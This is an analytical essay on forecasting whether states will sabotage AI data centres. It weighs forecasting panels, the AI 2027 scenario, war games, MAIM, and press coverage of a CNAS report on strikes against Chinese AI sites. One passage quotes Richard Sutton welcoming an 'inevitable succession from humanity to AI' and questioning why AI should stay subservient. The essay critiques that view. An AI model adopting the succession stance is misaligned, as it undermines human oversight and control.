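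The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a crowd-forecasting project that has since closed, drew forecasts from 67 people on whether a state would use AI to disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026 (*Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption*, 2025). Their final forecast was 4 per cent, and no attack met the criteria. The Brier score of (0.04 − 0)² = 0.0016 is excellent, but it overstates the crowd's foresight, because the final forecast was made just before the question closed, when there was almost no time left for an attack. Even 4 per cent was rather high by then, unless people thought that evidence of an earlier attack might still come out.

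The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the People's Liberation Army invade, blockade, or attack the main island* has the same problem. Its 79 forecasters finished at 0.33 per cent for a six-month period that was over by September 2024. Metaculus's 20 per cent, spread evenly over the time to 2028, is about 4.4 per cent for every six months, or 13 times as much. Much of that gap may arise because the RAND forecast was made at the end of its period and the Metaculus forecast much nearer the start of its own.

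These panels give answers that can be scored, which prominent individuals do less often. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* collects predictions by such individuals. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, said in 2021 that China could invade within two years, and in 2023 he extended that by another two years. In 2022 Oriana Skylar Mastro, an American scholar, put the chance that China would use force of some kind in the next five years at 100 per cent. If China uses no force by the end of 2027, her forecast will get a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. Taiwan's defence minister said only that China would have the capability to invade by 2025, which is easy to mistake for a prediction that it would invade.

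### How accurate panels are

Much of the evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began in 2011. The Good Judgment Project, co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, won. Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) uses the term "superforecasters" mostly for people who finished in the top 2 per cent in a year of the tournament. It cites research showing that they stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions. This matters because a large tournament will always have some lucky winners. If the results were all luck, only about one in 50 of one year's top 2 per cent would repeat that result the next year.

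Most of the tournament questions closed within a year, while the sabotage question covers five. For *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked five, ten and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster, as forecasts looked further ahead, on the subjects where specialists had no advantage at short range.

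That gives some hope for five-year forecasts about military technology, but specialists in nuclear proliferation had decades of history to study. Nobody has comparable experience of states attacking data centres to slow AI. Tetlock and colleagues also asked about things that rarely change, so a forecaster could do fairly well by expecting little change.

Long-range forecasters get feedback very slowly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) reports what professional forecasters at Metaculus predicted in September 2022 about US–China tension and the use of nuclear weapons. Most of the questions had a horizon of about five years, so the forecasts can't be fully scored until late 2027 or later. The forecasters may change their methods several times before they learn whether the first one worked.

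Shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, *900 forecasters on whether Russia will invade Ukraine* reported that Metaculus's weighted forecast gave an invasion that year a 65 per cent chance, while the ordinary median of the crowd was 79 per cent. Their Brier scores are 0.12 and 0.04, so the median did better, though one case can't show which method is better in general. Both did much better than a 50 per cent forecast, which would have scored 0.25.

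People could see the Russian army gathering at Ukraine's border, and China would have trouble hiding the ships it needed to invade Taiwan. A crowd can follow such signs and update its forecast every day. A covert attack on Northfield would give outsiders far fewer signs, so the crowd's success with Ukraine is more reason to trust it on invasion than on sabotage.

### When the panel underestimates AI

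The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked about a set of very hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed on 20 December. The institute concluded that its median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress, as experts and superforecasters had on three earlier benchmarks.

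A commenter on the institute's report pointed out that the problem set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had together solved three, with no more than one each. The jump in ability may therefore be smaller than it looks. The experts were still wrong, because the question was about the best single model.

The panel's error about programming tests doesn't mean it is equally wrong about war. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people made forecasts in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. Anyone forecasting sabotage therefore can't safely ignore either group, and averaging their forecasts won't correct a mistake that both make.

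LEAP's experts and superforecasters may both be wrong about the size of the AI industry. The median expert expected the world's data centres of at least 100 megawatts to total 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, and superforecasters expected 86. Europe 2031 notes that the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios, had predicted 435 gigawatts of AI compute alone by 2030. The definitions differ, since the panel's figure includes ordinary cloud sites and leaves out small AI ones, but that can't explain most of a nearly fivefold gap. If the AI Futures Project is closer, governments will have far more compute to fight over in 2030 than the panel expects.

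Readers can also mistake what a panel's percentage measures. One LEAP question asked panellists what share of the panel would later agree that a given description of AI progress had come true. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as probabilities and then corrected itself, as recorded in a discussion below its *Introducing LEAP*. Suppose everybody on a panel expects a fifth of its members to say in 2030 that progress was rapid. They might all be certain that progress will be slow and that a fifth of their colleagues will misjudge it, so their answer of 20 per cent isn't a probability of rapid progress.

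### The fight over compute in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues. It follows two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent, as AI systems take over more and more of AI research. It has two alternative endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Many readers remember it as a prediction of conflict over compute, so this section checks what the two governments do in it and whether any of those actions would count under the sabotage question.

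| Time in the story | What happens | Would it count? |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | China, with about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, pools its researchers and sends most of its new chips to one guarded site. | No, nobody attacks anything. |
| Early 2027 | Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model. | No, the data centre keeps running. |
| Soon afterwards | The American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do no serious damage. | No, they don't stop the site for a week. |
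| The same period | Both countries move forces around Taiwan. | No, a deployment isn't an attack. |
| Later in 2027 | American officials consider physical attacks on Chinese data centres. | No, a plan isn't an attack. |
| Slowdown ending | Washington transfers rival companies' compute to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20 to 50 per cent. | No, a state is dividing up compute at home. |

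The steps are connected. China concentrates its chips because it has too few to waste, and the shortage also makes the American model worth stealing. The theft prompts the American cyberattacks, which fail partly because the Chinese site is isolated from the internet. Although concentrating the chips makes them easier to guard against hackers, it also makes them easier to hit with missiles, so physical attack becomes the stronger option once the cyberattacks fail.

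Neither ending of *AI 2027*, the best-known story of a fight over compute, has one country bombing the other's data centres. If events followed either ending, the sabotage question would resolve as "no" under both the any-attack wording and the stricter one. Someone who cites the scenario to support a high probability of attack is relying more on its tone than on the events it describes.

### Why a detailed story convinces people

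Each step in the table makes the next one easier to imagine, but the whole sequence can't be more probable than its least probable step. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a test of how people judge such sequences. The participants were 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Another estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension.

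Every case in which both things happen is also a case in which relations break down, so for any two events

P(invasion and break) ≤ P(break)

The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the break alone and 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high, for the invasion and the break together. (These are geometric means, which stop a few very large answers from dominating.) The invasion of Poland provided a reason for a sudden break in relations that otherwise seemed unexplained.

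No individual contradicted himself, because each group saw only one version. The experiment also doesn't show which figure was wrong. People in the first group may have given too low an answer because they hadn't thought of Poland, in which case the longer version was helpful. The same point is a fair defence of scenarios in general. A reader of *AI 2027* who had never considered that a theft might lead to sabotage in retaliation may reasonably raise the probability of sabotage by any route. It would be a mistake, though, to give this route a higher probability than sabotage as a whole.

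A forecaster can check for the mistake by estimating the probability of the general event first. Suppose someone gives a 2 per cent chance to "State A attacks Northfield" and then 5 per cent to "State B steals a model, State A retaliates with a failed cyberattack, and State A then attacks Northfield." At least one estimate has to change. If 5 per cent is right for the story, the probability of the general event is 5 per cent plus whatever the other routes to an attack add.

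### What the authors' own grades cover

Early in 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project checked the scenario's first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that the measurable things it predicted, such as test scores and spending, were moving at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Most of its descriptions of what AI would be like were on schedule. That is a respectable result for such a specific forecast, though they were assessing their own work. Publishing the assessment made it easier for critics to hold them to account.

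If everything moved at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the theft of OpenBrain's model would come about 34 months after publication (22 ÷ 0.65) instead of 22, moving it from February 2027 to February 2028. But a spy agency's timetable doesn't have to slow down with AI progress, because it depends on the agency's skill and the company's security.

The grades cover very little of the conflict, most of which the scenario places in 2027. They are evidence that the authors understand AI development, but someone can understand AI very well and still be unable to predict what a president will do after a theft. If skill at predicting AI progress were unrelated to skill at predicting wars, a high grade on progress would be no evidence that the war plot is accurate. The two skills may be related, since careful people tend to be careful about more than one subject, but nobody has measured how strongly.

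The scenario assumes that export controls keep China short of chips, but in December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. If China can buy more of the chips it needs, it has less reason to put everything into one site, which makes the scenario's later steps less likely.

### Several futures instead of one

*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research speeds itself up and whether a single actor or several competing ones control the most advanced development. The set is meant to let policymakers test a plan against all of these futures. A plan to protect data centres, for example, might look essential in one and wasteful in another.

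In the "Plateau" scenario, progress slows by late 2026 because developers run short of good data and investors lose patience. Defence analysts stop expecting AI to bring a decisive military advantage, and talk of an arms race fades, which removes the main motive for a preventive attack. In one of the two endings, progress revives and a research group strips the safeguards from a model that anyone can download, which starts a wave of automated hacking. American authorities then shut down thousands of infected servers in the United States, at a cost of billions of dollars. A forecast that considered only hostile states would leave out this way of losing compute.

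The Centre's ten scenarios shouldn't be given a 10 per cent chance each, because it chose them partly to provoke thought and some already fit events badly. For example, "Plateau" has AI slowing down in the same period that early results from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel show it exceeding experts' expectations. Agreement between scenarios can also mislead. Europe 2031 bases its compute projection largely on the AI Futures Project's, so the two are closer to one estimate than to two. Europe 2031 does assume slower growth, with the annual growth factor falling from about 2.2 now to 1.25 by 2031, mainly because of shortages of chip-making machines.

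Some scenario writers use the word "forecast" for work that contains no probabilities. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) offers "model-based qualitative forecasts" of how states will compete over AI. Its diagram shows how an arms race could give a state reason to damage its rival's chips, electricity or water supply. The diagram shows the direction of each influence but not its strength. Clancy and Naugle plan to turn it into a numerical simulation, which would need a figure for each one.

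Panels can attach numbers to scenarios, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University tried to do in 2020 with its Foretell project. Crowds forecast specific, near-term events well but struggle with the large questions policymakers care about, according to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020). Foretell therefore broke its scenarios for AI and US–China relations into things its 1,000 members could forecast, such as the volume of trade between the two countries. CSET's *Future Indices* then compared the crowd's answers with past trends to see which scenario the world was moving towards. The first results pointed towards the two scenarios with rising US–China tension and more military spending on AI research.

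For the sabotage question, the measures might include export licences for AI chips, insurance prices for data centres and the number of large sites that attackers damage each year. This fits Chris Adams's experience, described in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, that forecasts of quantities in the middle of their range are more useful than yes-or-no questions about rare events. A crowd that forecasts several such numbers every year can learn from its errors long before 2032. However, the measures may not track the risk of sabotage, because trade could collapse without anybody attacking a data centre.

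Another method is to ask for a probability within each scenario. In May and June 2026, LEAP did this for a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave it a 0.08 per cent chance by 2030 if AI progress is slow and 1 per cent if it is rapid. A forecaster can treat sabotage the same way. To use invented numbers, they might give an attack with a documented motive a 6 per cent chance if progress is rapid and 1 per cent if it is slow, and give rapid progress a 20 per cent chance.

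(0.2 × 6) + (0.8 × 1) = 2 per cent

If the forecaster doubled the chance of rapid progress to 40 per cent because of the panel's record, the sabotage estimate would rise to 3 per cent. An expert panel can therefore be badly wrong about AI while the sabotage estimate is off by only a percentage point or so. The 6 per cent figure matters at least as much, and benchmark results cannot correct it.

The same LEAP survey shows how easily a well-worded question can miss the event people care about. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, but the order didn't count because the models were already on the market.

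### How a war game works

Panel members forecast what leaders will do, while players in a war game take the leaders' places. The organisers describe a situation and give each team a role, such as a government or a company. The teams decide what to do, often in secret. Umpires then work out the results, sometimes by rolling dice, and describe the new situation for the next turn. The discussion afterwards can be as useful as the play, because the teams learn what the others knew and intended.

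In Intelligence Rising, one of the longest-running games about AI, teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. They divide their resources between research, security and political moves over several simulated years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games in four years. In these games, races between teams often made the simulated world less stable. Players regularly negotiated international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change a game's course.

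These findings support the bargaining argument in one respect, since the players looked for deals and then had trouble keeping them. But the findings come from what the organisers noticed and remembered, and organisers are likely to remember a dramatic betrayal better than an agreement that held.

RAND's approach is more repeatable. For *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran a scenario called "Robot Insurgency" four times. The players formed a mock Principals Committee, the group of senior officials on the US National Security Council, and had to recommend a response to the crisis. Running the scenario with different people helps separate the effect of the situation from the effect of the personalities. If all four committees want the same piece of information before they act, officials have good reason to make sure it will be available in a real crisis.

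Games are especially good at exposing misreadings. Suppose that in a game about Northfield, the umpire tells State A's team that the site's electricity use has doubled, and only State B's team knows that a large commercial customer is the cause. State A suspects a secret training run and breaks into the site's network to investigate. State B finds the intruders, assumes that sabotage will follow and puts its air defences on alert, which State A takes as proof that something important is happening at the site. Each team has made a defensible decision at every step. An analyst working alone would find it hard to invent this sequence, because they would know from the start why electricity use had doubled.

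### Why games don't give a frequency

Suppose State A's team attacks Northfield in nine games out of 30. That 30 per cent rate applies only once a crisis has begun, because a game usually starts with a crisis that the organisers chose to force hard decisions. If such a crisis has a 5 per cent chance of happening, and real leaders would behave exactly like the players, the probability that it happens and leads to an attack is 0.05 × 30 per cent, or 1.5 per cent.

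Real leaders probably won't behave like the players in a war game. Players may be more willing to attack because they don't risk losing a real city, have only a few hours to finish the story, and may be curious to see what an attack would do. But they also don't feel the fear, anger or exhaustion that could push a real government into attacking. Nobody knows which of these differences has the larger effect, so we can't correct a game's results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

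The rules also affect the results. An umpire who lets sabotage succeed on a die roll of four or more gives it a 50 per cent chance, while one who requires a six gives it about 17 per cent. Teams soon learn which actions work, so a series of games under the first rule will contain more sabotage than one under the second. In the games that Abecassis has seen, sabotage often slowed AI projects but never stopped them. That may reflect how teams recover from attacks or what the umpires believed about sabotage.

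The small number of games also limits what they can show. If an event has probability p in each game, the chance that it never appears in n independent games is (1 − p)ⁿ. With four games, that chance stays above 5 per cent until p passes 53 per cent, so an event that never came up in RAND's four runs could still happen in half of all such runs. With 43 games, the corresponding value of p is about 7 per cent, but this assumes the games are independent, and games that share designers, rules and many assumptions are not.

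Games and scenarios can also influence each other. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 exercises, with players in roles such as the president, the head of an AI company and the AI system itself, before it published *AI 2027*. If the same pattern of theft and retaliation appears in both the scenario and the group's games, it should therefore count as a single piece of evidence.

A forecaster can safely use a game to find options or misunderstandings to ask about. If State A's team kept Northfield from growing by buying up the world's spare transformers, the forecaster has found a way to delay a rival without attacking it. A panel could then estimate how likely governments are to try it, and the forecaster could lower the estimated probability of an attack if governments seemed to have more such alternatives than anyone had assumed.

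## Keeping a forecast apart from a recommendation

A forecaster who puts the chance of a raid on Northfield at 2 per cent isn't recommending a real raid, and neither is a war-game player who orders one in the game. Readers often take such forecasts as advice, and writers encourage this by moving from what states will do to what they should do without saying so.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume complained about this habit in the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). Writers on morality, he said, would begin with statements about God or human affairs, using "is" and "is not", then suddenly switch to "ought" and "ought not". "This change is imperceptible; but is, however, of the last consequence," he wrote, meaning that it matters enormously. Philosophers still argue about Hume's own view, but most take the lesson to be that factual statements alone never imply that anyone should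 do anything. Even if we knew that State A would attack Northfield in 2029, it wouldn't follow that State B should defend the site, abandon it or attack first.

Some philosophers have looked for exceptions. John Searle argued in 1964 that if Jones promises to pay Smith five dollars, it follows that Jones ought to pay. The usual reply is that this follows only for people who already think promises should be kept. Similarly, if State A had signed a treaty against attacking data centres, an attack would break the treaty's rules, but a forecast can't establish whether State A should obey those rules when it fears for its survival.

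### What a complete argument needs

Suppose that State B is deciding whether to buy better defences for Northfield, and that all the numbers are invented. A complete argument has a forecast, a value and a rule for combining them:

1. Without the new defences, State A has a 4 per cent chance of destroying Northfield by the end of 2031. With them, the chance is 1 per cent.
2. Losing Northfield would be as bad as losing 200 units of money, and the defences cost 10 units.
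3. State B should choose the option with the smaller average loss.

On these terms State B should buy the defences if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

where p₀ is the chance of losing the site without the defences, p₁ is the chance with them, L is the loss and C is the price. Here the left-hand side is 0.03 × 200 = 6, which is less than 10, so State B should keep its money. An official who also counted the lives of Northfield's staff might put the loss at 500. The left-hand side would then be 15, and the same forecast would support buying the defences.

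People can also disagree about the rule. A cautious official might guard against the worst outcome instead of using averages, even if that meant giving up almost anything else. Better forecasting won't settle this disagreement, because it is also about values.

Most forecasts supply only p₀, but the recommendation depends just as much on p₁, so a high p₀ alone does not justify a proposed measure. If the chance of losing Northfield were 40 per cent and no defence could reduce it, State B would have no reason to buy the defences. If the chance were 4 per cent and a cheap alarm system would halve it, the alarm might be well worth buying.

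### Two readers of the same forecast

Delaney, whose three-premise version of MAIM gave about 25 per cent, draws two conclusions from the argument. "Descriptive MAIM" is the claim that threats or acts of sabotage will stop the United States from developing ASI alone. "Normative MAIM" is the claim that the safest likely route to ASI is for the United States and China to advance together, slowly and under a continuing threat of sabotage, so people who want a good outcome should try to bring this about. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang defended both, and Delaney thinks some replies confused the two.

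To compare the policies, he describes three possible outcomes. In one, sabotage leads to nuclear war. In another, the two countries agree to slow down, which gives researchers more time to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In the third, China doesn't interfere and the United States races to ASI alone.

Imagine two readers, Ruth and Sam, who both accept Delaney's 25 per cent. They also agree on some invented figures. A regime of mutual sabotage has a 10 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, and otherwise the slowdown gives an 80 per cent chance of solving alignment. American racing gives a 60 per cent chance. Both readers rate nuclear war and an unaligned superintelligence at zero. If S is the value of a future that the two countries share and U is the value of one that the United States dominates, then

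Value of a sabotage regime = 0.9 × 0.8 × S = 0.72 × S

Value of American racing = 0.6 × U

| Reader | Shared future (S) | American-dominated future (U) | Sabotage regime | American racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 100 | 80 | 72 | 48 |
| Sam | 60 | 100 | 43 | 60 |

Ruth prefers the sabotage regime and Sam prefers racing, although they agree about every probability. The policies Delaney lists for people like them are almost opposites. Ruth would build data centres in remote places, away from other important infrastructure, so that a rival could disable one with fewer deaths. She would stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals who can spy on a project and disrupt it with cyberattacks have less need for missiles. Sam would harden the sites, prepare to spread training over many locations and commit the United States to severe retaliation. Someone who saw only these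 two lists might think Ruth and Sam disagreed about how likely an attack was.

Delaney also lists measures that both could support, such as research on alignment and on ways to verify an agreement to pause or limit AI development.

He names three factors on which reasonable people differ: how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve alignment, and how good a future shared with China would be. But the second is a forecast, and evidence could change it. If Sam came to believe that racing gave only a 40 per cent chance of solving alignment, he would value racing at 40, slightly less than the sabotage regime, and would prefer the regime without having changed his values. Before arguing about MAIM as a policy, it helps to find out whether the other person has different values or only different estimates of the probabilities.

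People also make the reverse mistake and reject a forecast because they dislike what it predicts. Someone who thinks mutual sabotage would be a disaster may conclude that states won't try it. Their dislike would be relevant if the leaders who would have to order the sabotage shared it, but whether they do needs its own evidence.

### "It's inevitable, so we should accept it"

Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems through rewards. In July 2023 he recorded a talk on AI succession for a conference in Shanghai. When he announced it, he wrote that we should prepare for, but not fear, "the inevitable succession from humanity to AI".

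If AI systems were certain to replace us whatever we did, it would be pointless to try to stop them and odd to tell people they ought to. But the certainty wouldn't give anyone a reason to welcome being replaced. Everyone knows they will die, and most people still go to the doctor, because they care when and how it happens.

Forecasters who call an outcome "inevitable" also rarely mean that it is 100 per cent likely. Suppose a forecaster thinks an outcome is 95 per cent likely and that a great effort could reduce this to 90. The effort would prevent the outcome in five cases out of a hundred, as would an effort that reduced a 10 per cent risk to 5. People find the second effort much more appealing, perhaps because a 90 per cent risk still feels like defeat.

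Besides appealing to inevitability, Sutton made the value judgment that his argument needs. He described future AI systems as greater beings, asked why we would want to keep them subservient and suggested that we could take pride in them as an extension of humanity. A reader can accept his forecast but reject this judgment, or share his admiration for such beings but think that they will never exist.

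With the sabotage question, the equivalent mistake is to conclude that negotiations are a waste of time because some state will eventually attack a data centre. Even if that forecast is right, negotiations that delayed an attack from 2028 to 2045 could be very valuable.

### "The strongest will win, so they should"

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, predicted a far larger conflict in *The Artilect War* (2005). He expected humanity to divide later this century into "Cosmists", who want to build machines with godlike intelligence ("artilects"), and "Terrans", who want to prevent it. He thought the resulting war could kill billions of people. He presented this as a warning, although he was torn and sympathized strongly with the Cosmists.

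De Garis's forecast supports contradictory advice. A Terran who believes it has a reason to strike before the machines become too powerful to stop, while a Cosmist who believes it has a reason to build faster or to hide the work. A more accurate date for the war would not be enough to decide what either of them should do.

Winning such a war would not show that artilects deserved to rule. If the forecast were that the Terrans would win, a Cosmist would almost certainly not agree that the Terrans deserved to rule. De Garis's Cosmists want artilects because they value very great intelligence for its own sake. They would still value it if they expected to lose, so their argument does not depend on a prediction about who is stronger.

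The same test works on more ordinary claims. Five American companies own about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, which is a good reason to think they would be hard to beat in a contest for more. If a writer concludes that they are therefore the right people to control AI, a reader can ask whether a Chinese company with 71 per cent would be too. The writer may reply that success is a sign of competence, but that is another factual claim, and a company can be good at buying chips without being a good judge of how to use them.

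### "Our rivals will do it, so we may"

What rivals will do is often relevant to a recommendation. In the earlier model of an AI race, a country that keeps a slow pace does worse if its rival accelerates, so working out the consequences of a slow pace requires forecasting the rival's behaviour. But those consequences show only what would be prudent. To conclude that an act is permissible, a writer needs another premise, such as that a state may do to others whatever they would do to it.

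The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is an influential Washington think tank. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, recommends preparing to "reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first". Stokes argues that China's alleged record of stealing American intellectual property gives the United States a legal and normative justification. His argument is about past rather than future conduct, but it has the same gap. The record might support a claim to compensation, or a rule that thieves can't complain about theft, and these principles would justify different amounts of stealing.

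Swapping the countries' names is a good way to find the missing principle. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, which criticises Stokes, asks whether China would also be justified in bombing American data centres to protect itself. Anyone who says yes for one country and no for the other must think the two governments differ in some relevant way, such as how they would use AGI. They may be right, but they should describe the difference, because their recommendation depends on it.

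### What CNAS recommended and what readers heard

CNAS published Stokes's report on 27 August 2026. Within two weeks, readers in several countries had seen headlines saying that a former White House official wanted to bomb China's data centres.

Stokes assumes, without predicting it, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and uses what he calls "informed speculation" to consider how the United States and China would behave. He describes four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. His factual conclusions are fairly calm. China's AI community is less focused on AGI than Silicon Valley is, and may never make it the main goal. A country that built AGI wouldn't automatically dominate the other, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, which could prove unworkable.

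The report ends with nine recommendations, including diplomatic channels with China, a better way of tracking progress towards AGI, and programmes to cushion its effects on society. The recommendation closest to the sabotage question is that the government should hold an exercise on "when and how" it might step in to keep China from building AGI.

The full CNAS report discusses strikes, including strikes before China has AGI, but its summary doesn't mention bombs or missiles. A reader who searched only the summary might wrongly think that journalists had invented the subject. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's observation that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". TechRadar quotes his judgement that kinetic attacks (those using missiles and bombs) would be "the most dangerous" option and the most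 likely to lead to escalation. Both claims are descriptive, and someone who opposes any attack on China could make them too.

The imperceptible change from "is" to "ought" that Hume described appeared in press coverage of the report. Wilkins and TechRadar quote the same words from Stokes, who describes how a country that is behind in the race might "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems". Wilkins introduces the quotation by saying that the United States "could" do this, while TechRadar says that Stokes thinks it "should". Wilkins's version fits better with the report's stated aim of examining the choices that the two governments would face.

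Other outlets went further or blurred the difference. The headline of WinFuture's German article *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) translates as "Mad proposal: US should bomb China's AGI data centres". The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* is an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, which the OECD says doesn't represent its official views. Within three sentences, the entry goes from a report "suggesting" strikes to a "proposal" and then a "recommendation".

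| Source | What the United States is supposed to do | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, on kinetic attacks | nothing yet; attacks would be the most dangerous option | description of an option |
| CNAS, recommendations | rehearse when and how it might intervene | proposal to prepare |
| Wilkins, headline | consider military strikes | proposal to consider |
| TechRadar and WinFuture, headlines | bomb data centres | proposal to attack |
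| OECD, entry | carry out strikes, as a think tank "proposes" | proposal to attack |

Wilkins's headline is defensible, since an exercise on how to intervene would presumably consider military strikes. The last two rows are wrong about what Stokes recommended. Wilkins and TechRadar also both say that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, but he only asks what would follow if it were close.

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, replied angrily. Its editorial first says, accurately, that the report "openly discusses" strikes, but later refers to what it means to "advocate" them. It also quotes Stokes as saying that the task was to work backwards from the science to the policy implications, and calls this an admission that he had wanted to influence policy from the start. Stokes was comparing AGI with nuclear weapons, which earlier policymakers had to understand before they could plan for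 them. The report ends with nine recommendations to policymakers, so it was obviously meant to influence them.

The editorial makes some better points. People move between CNAS and the government, so CNAS's ideas are more likely than most to become policy. The Global Times also objects that discussing an attack helps keep it politically possible, and that objection doesn't depend on a misreading.

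Stokes's defenders can't dismiss all this by calling the report a mere scenario. An exercise on "when and how" to intervene leaves out the question of whether to intervene at all. The participants could still conclude that there was no good time, but a team asked to choose a moment will tend to choose one. At an online event a week after publication, Stokes also said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. That is a proposal to prepare for an attack, not to carry one out. The advice about stealing AGI technology, which attracted much less attention than the bombs, is also a proposal to prepare.

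CNAS's publicity makes the report sound milder than it is. Its newsletter *Sharper* (2026) says that Stokes "considers how this competition would play out" and what choices the two sides would face. Readers couldn't tell from this that he wants the government to rehearse an intervention or prepare a theft.

To get from the report's facts to the headlines' conclusion, a writer would need to add a good deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike would reduce the chance of China gaining a decisive lead from 10 per cent to 5, but would create a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war. If D is how bad such a lead would be and W is how bad the war would be, the strike is worthwhile only if

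0.05 × D > 0.02 × W

so D has to be more than 40 per cent of W. A writer who favours the strike must therefore think that Chinese dominance would be at least two-fifths as bad as a nuclear war, even before counting the people whom the strike itself would kill. Stokes's finding that AGI wouldn't automatically bring dominance makes the strike harder to justify, because it lowers the 10 per cent. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog organisation in Washington, warned that strikes on Chinese data centres would risk a war between nuclear powers. This is a good objection to the policy, whether or not anybody has proposed it.

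The report is only weak evidence about what Washington will do, because think tanks recommend many exercises that nobody holds.

### A writer who did propose force

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a much more drastic proposal in TIME in March 2023. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought they should even accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

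His argument is easier to follow than the press version of Stokes's because he states each part. He forecasts that if anyone builds a superhuman AI in anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth will die. His value judgement is that human extinction is worse than a war, and his recommendation is the ban and its enforcement. Most people who reject the recommendation do so because they reject the forecast, and they can say so without guessing what he wants.

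Some readers thought that he had called for nuclear strikes on data centres or for violence by private citizens. He later denied both. He was proposing that states enforce an agreement with predictable, lawful force, so that anybody could avoid an attack by not building the cluster. He opposed individual violence and also thought it wouldn't work. This clarification is consistent with the article, which was about governments, but it doesn't soften his proposal that states be ready to bomb a data centre even in a country that had never signed the agreement.

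An air strike of this kind would count under both wordings of the sabotage question, because the governments responsible would announce the reason. But Yudkowsky gave no probability that any government would follow his advice, and a forecaster who agrees with his whole article could still think a strike unlikely. The forecaster would have to estimate how likely states are to sign such an agreement in time, how likely someone is to defy it, and how likely the others are then to use force. With invented figures of 5, 20 and 40 per cent, the probability of a strike is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.4 per cent.

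### Whether values get into the forecast anyway

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that facts and values can't be separated so neatly. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner added that it would be instructive to know how certain the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic test wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

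An intelligence analyst who has to decide whether to warn that State A will attack Northfield is in the same position. If F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of missing a real attack, the analyst should give the warning when the probability is above

F ÷ (F + M)

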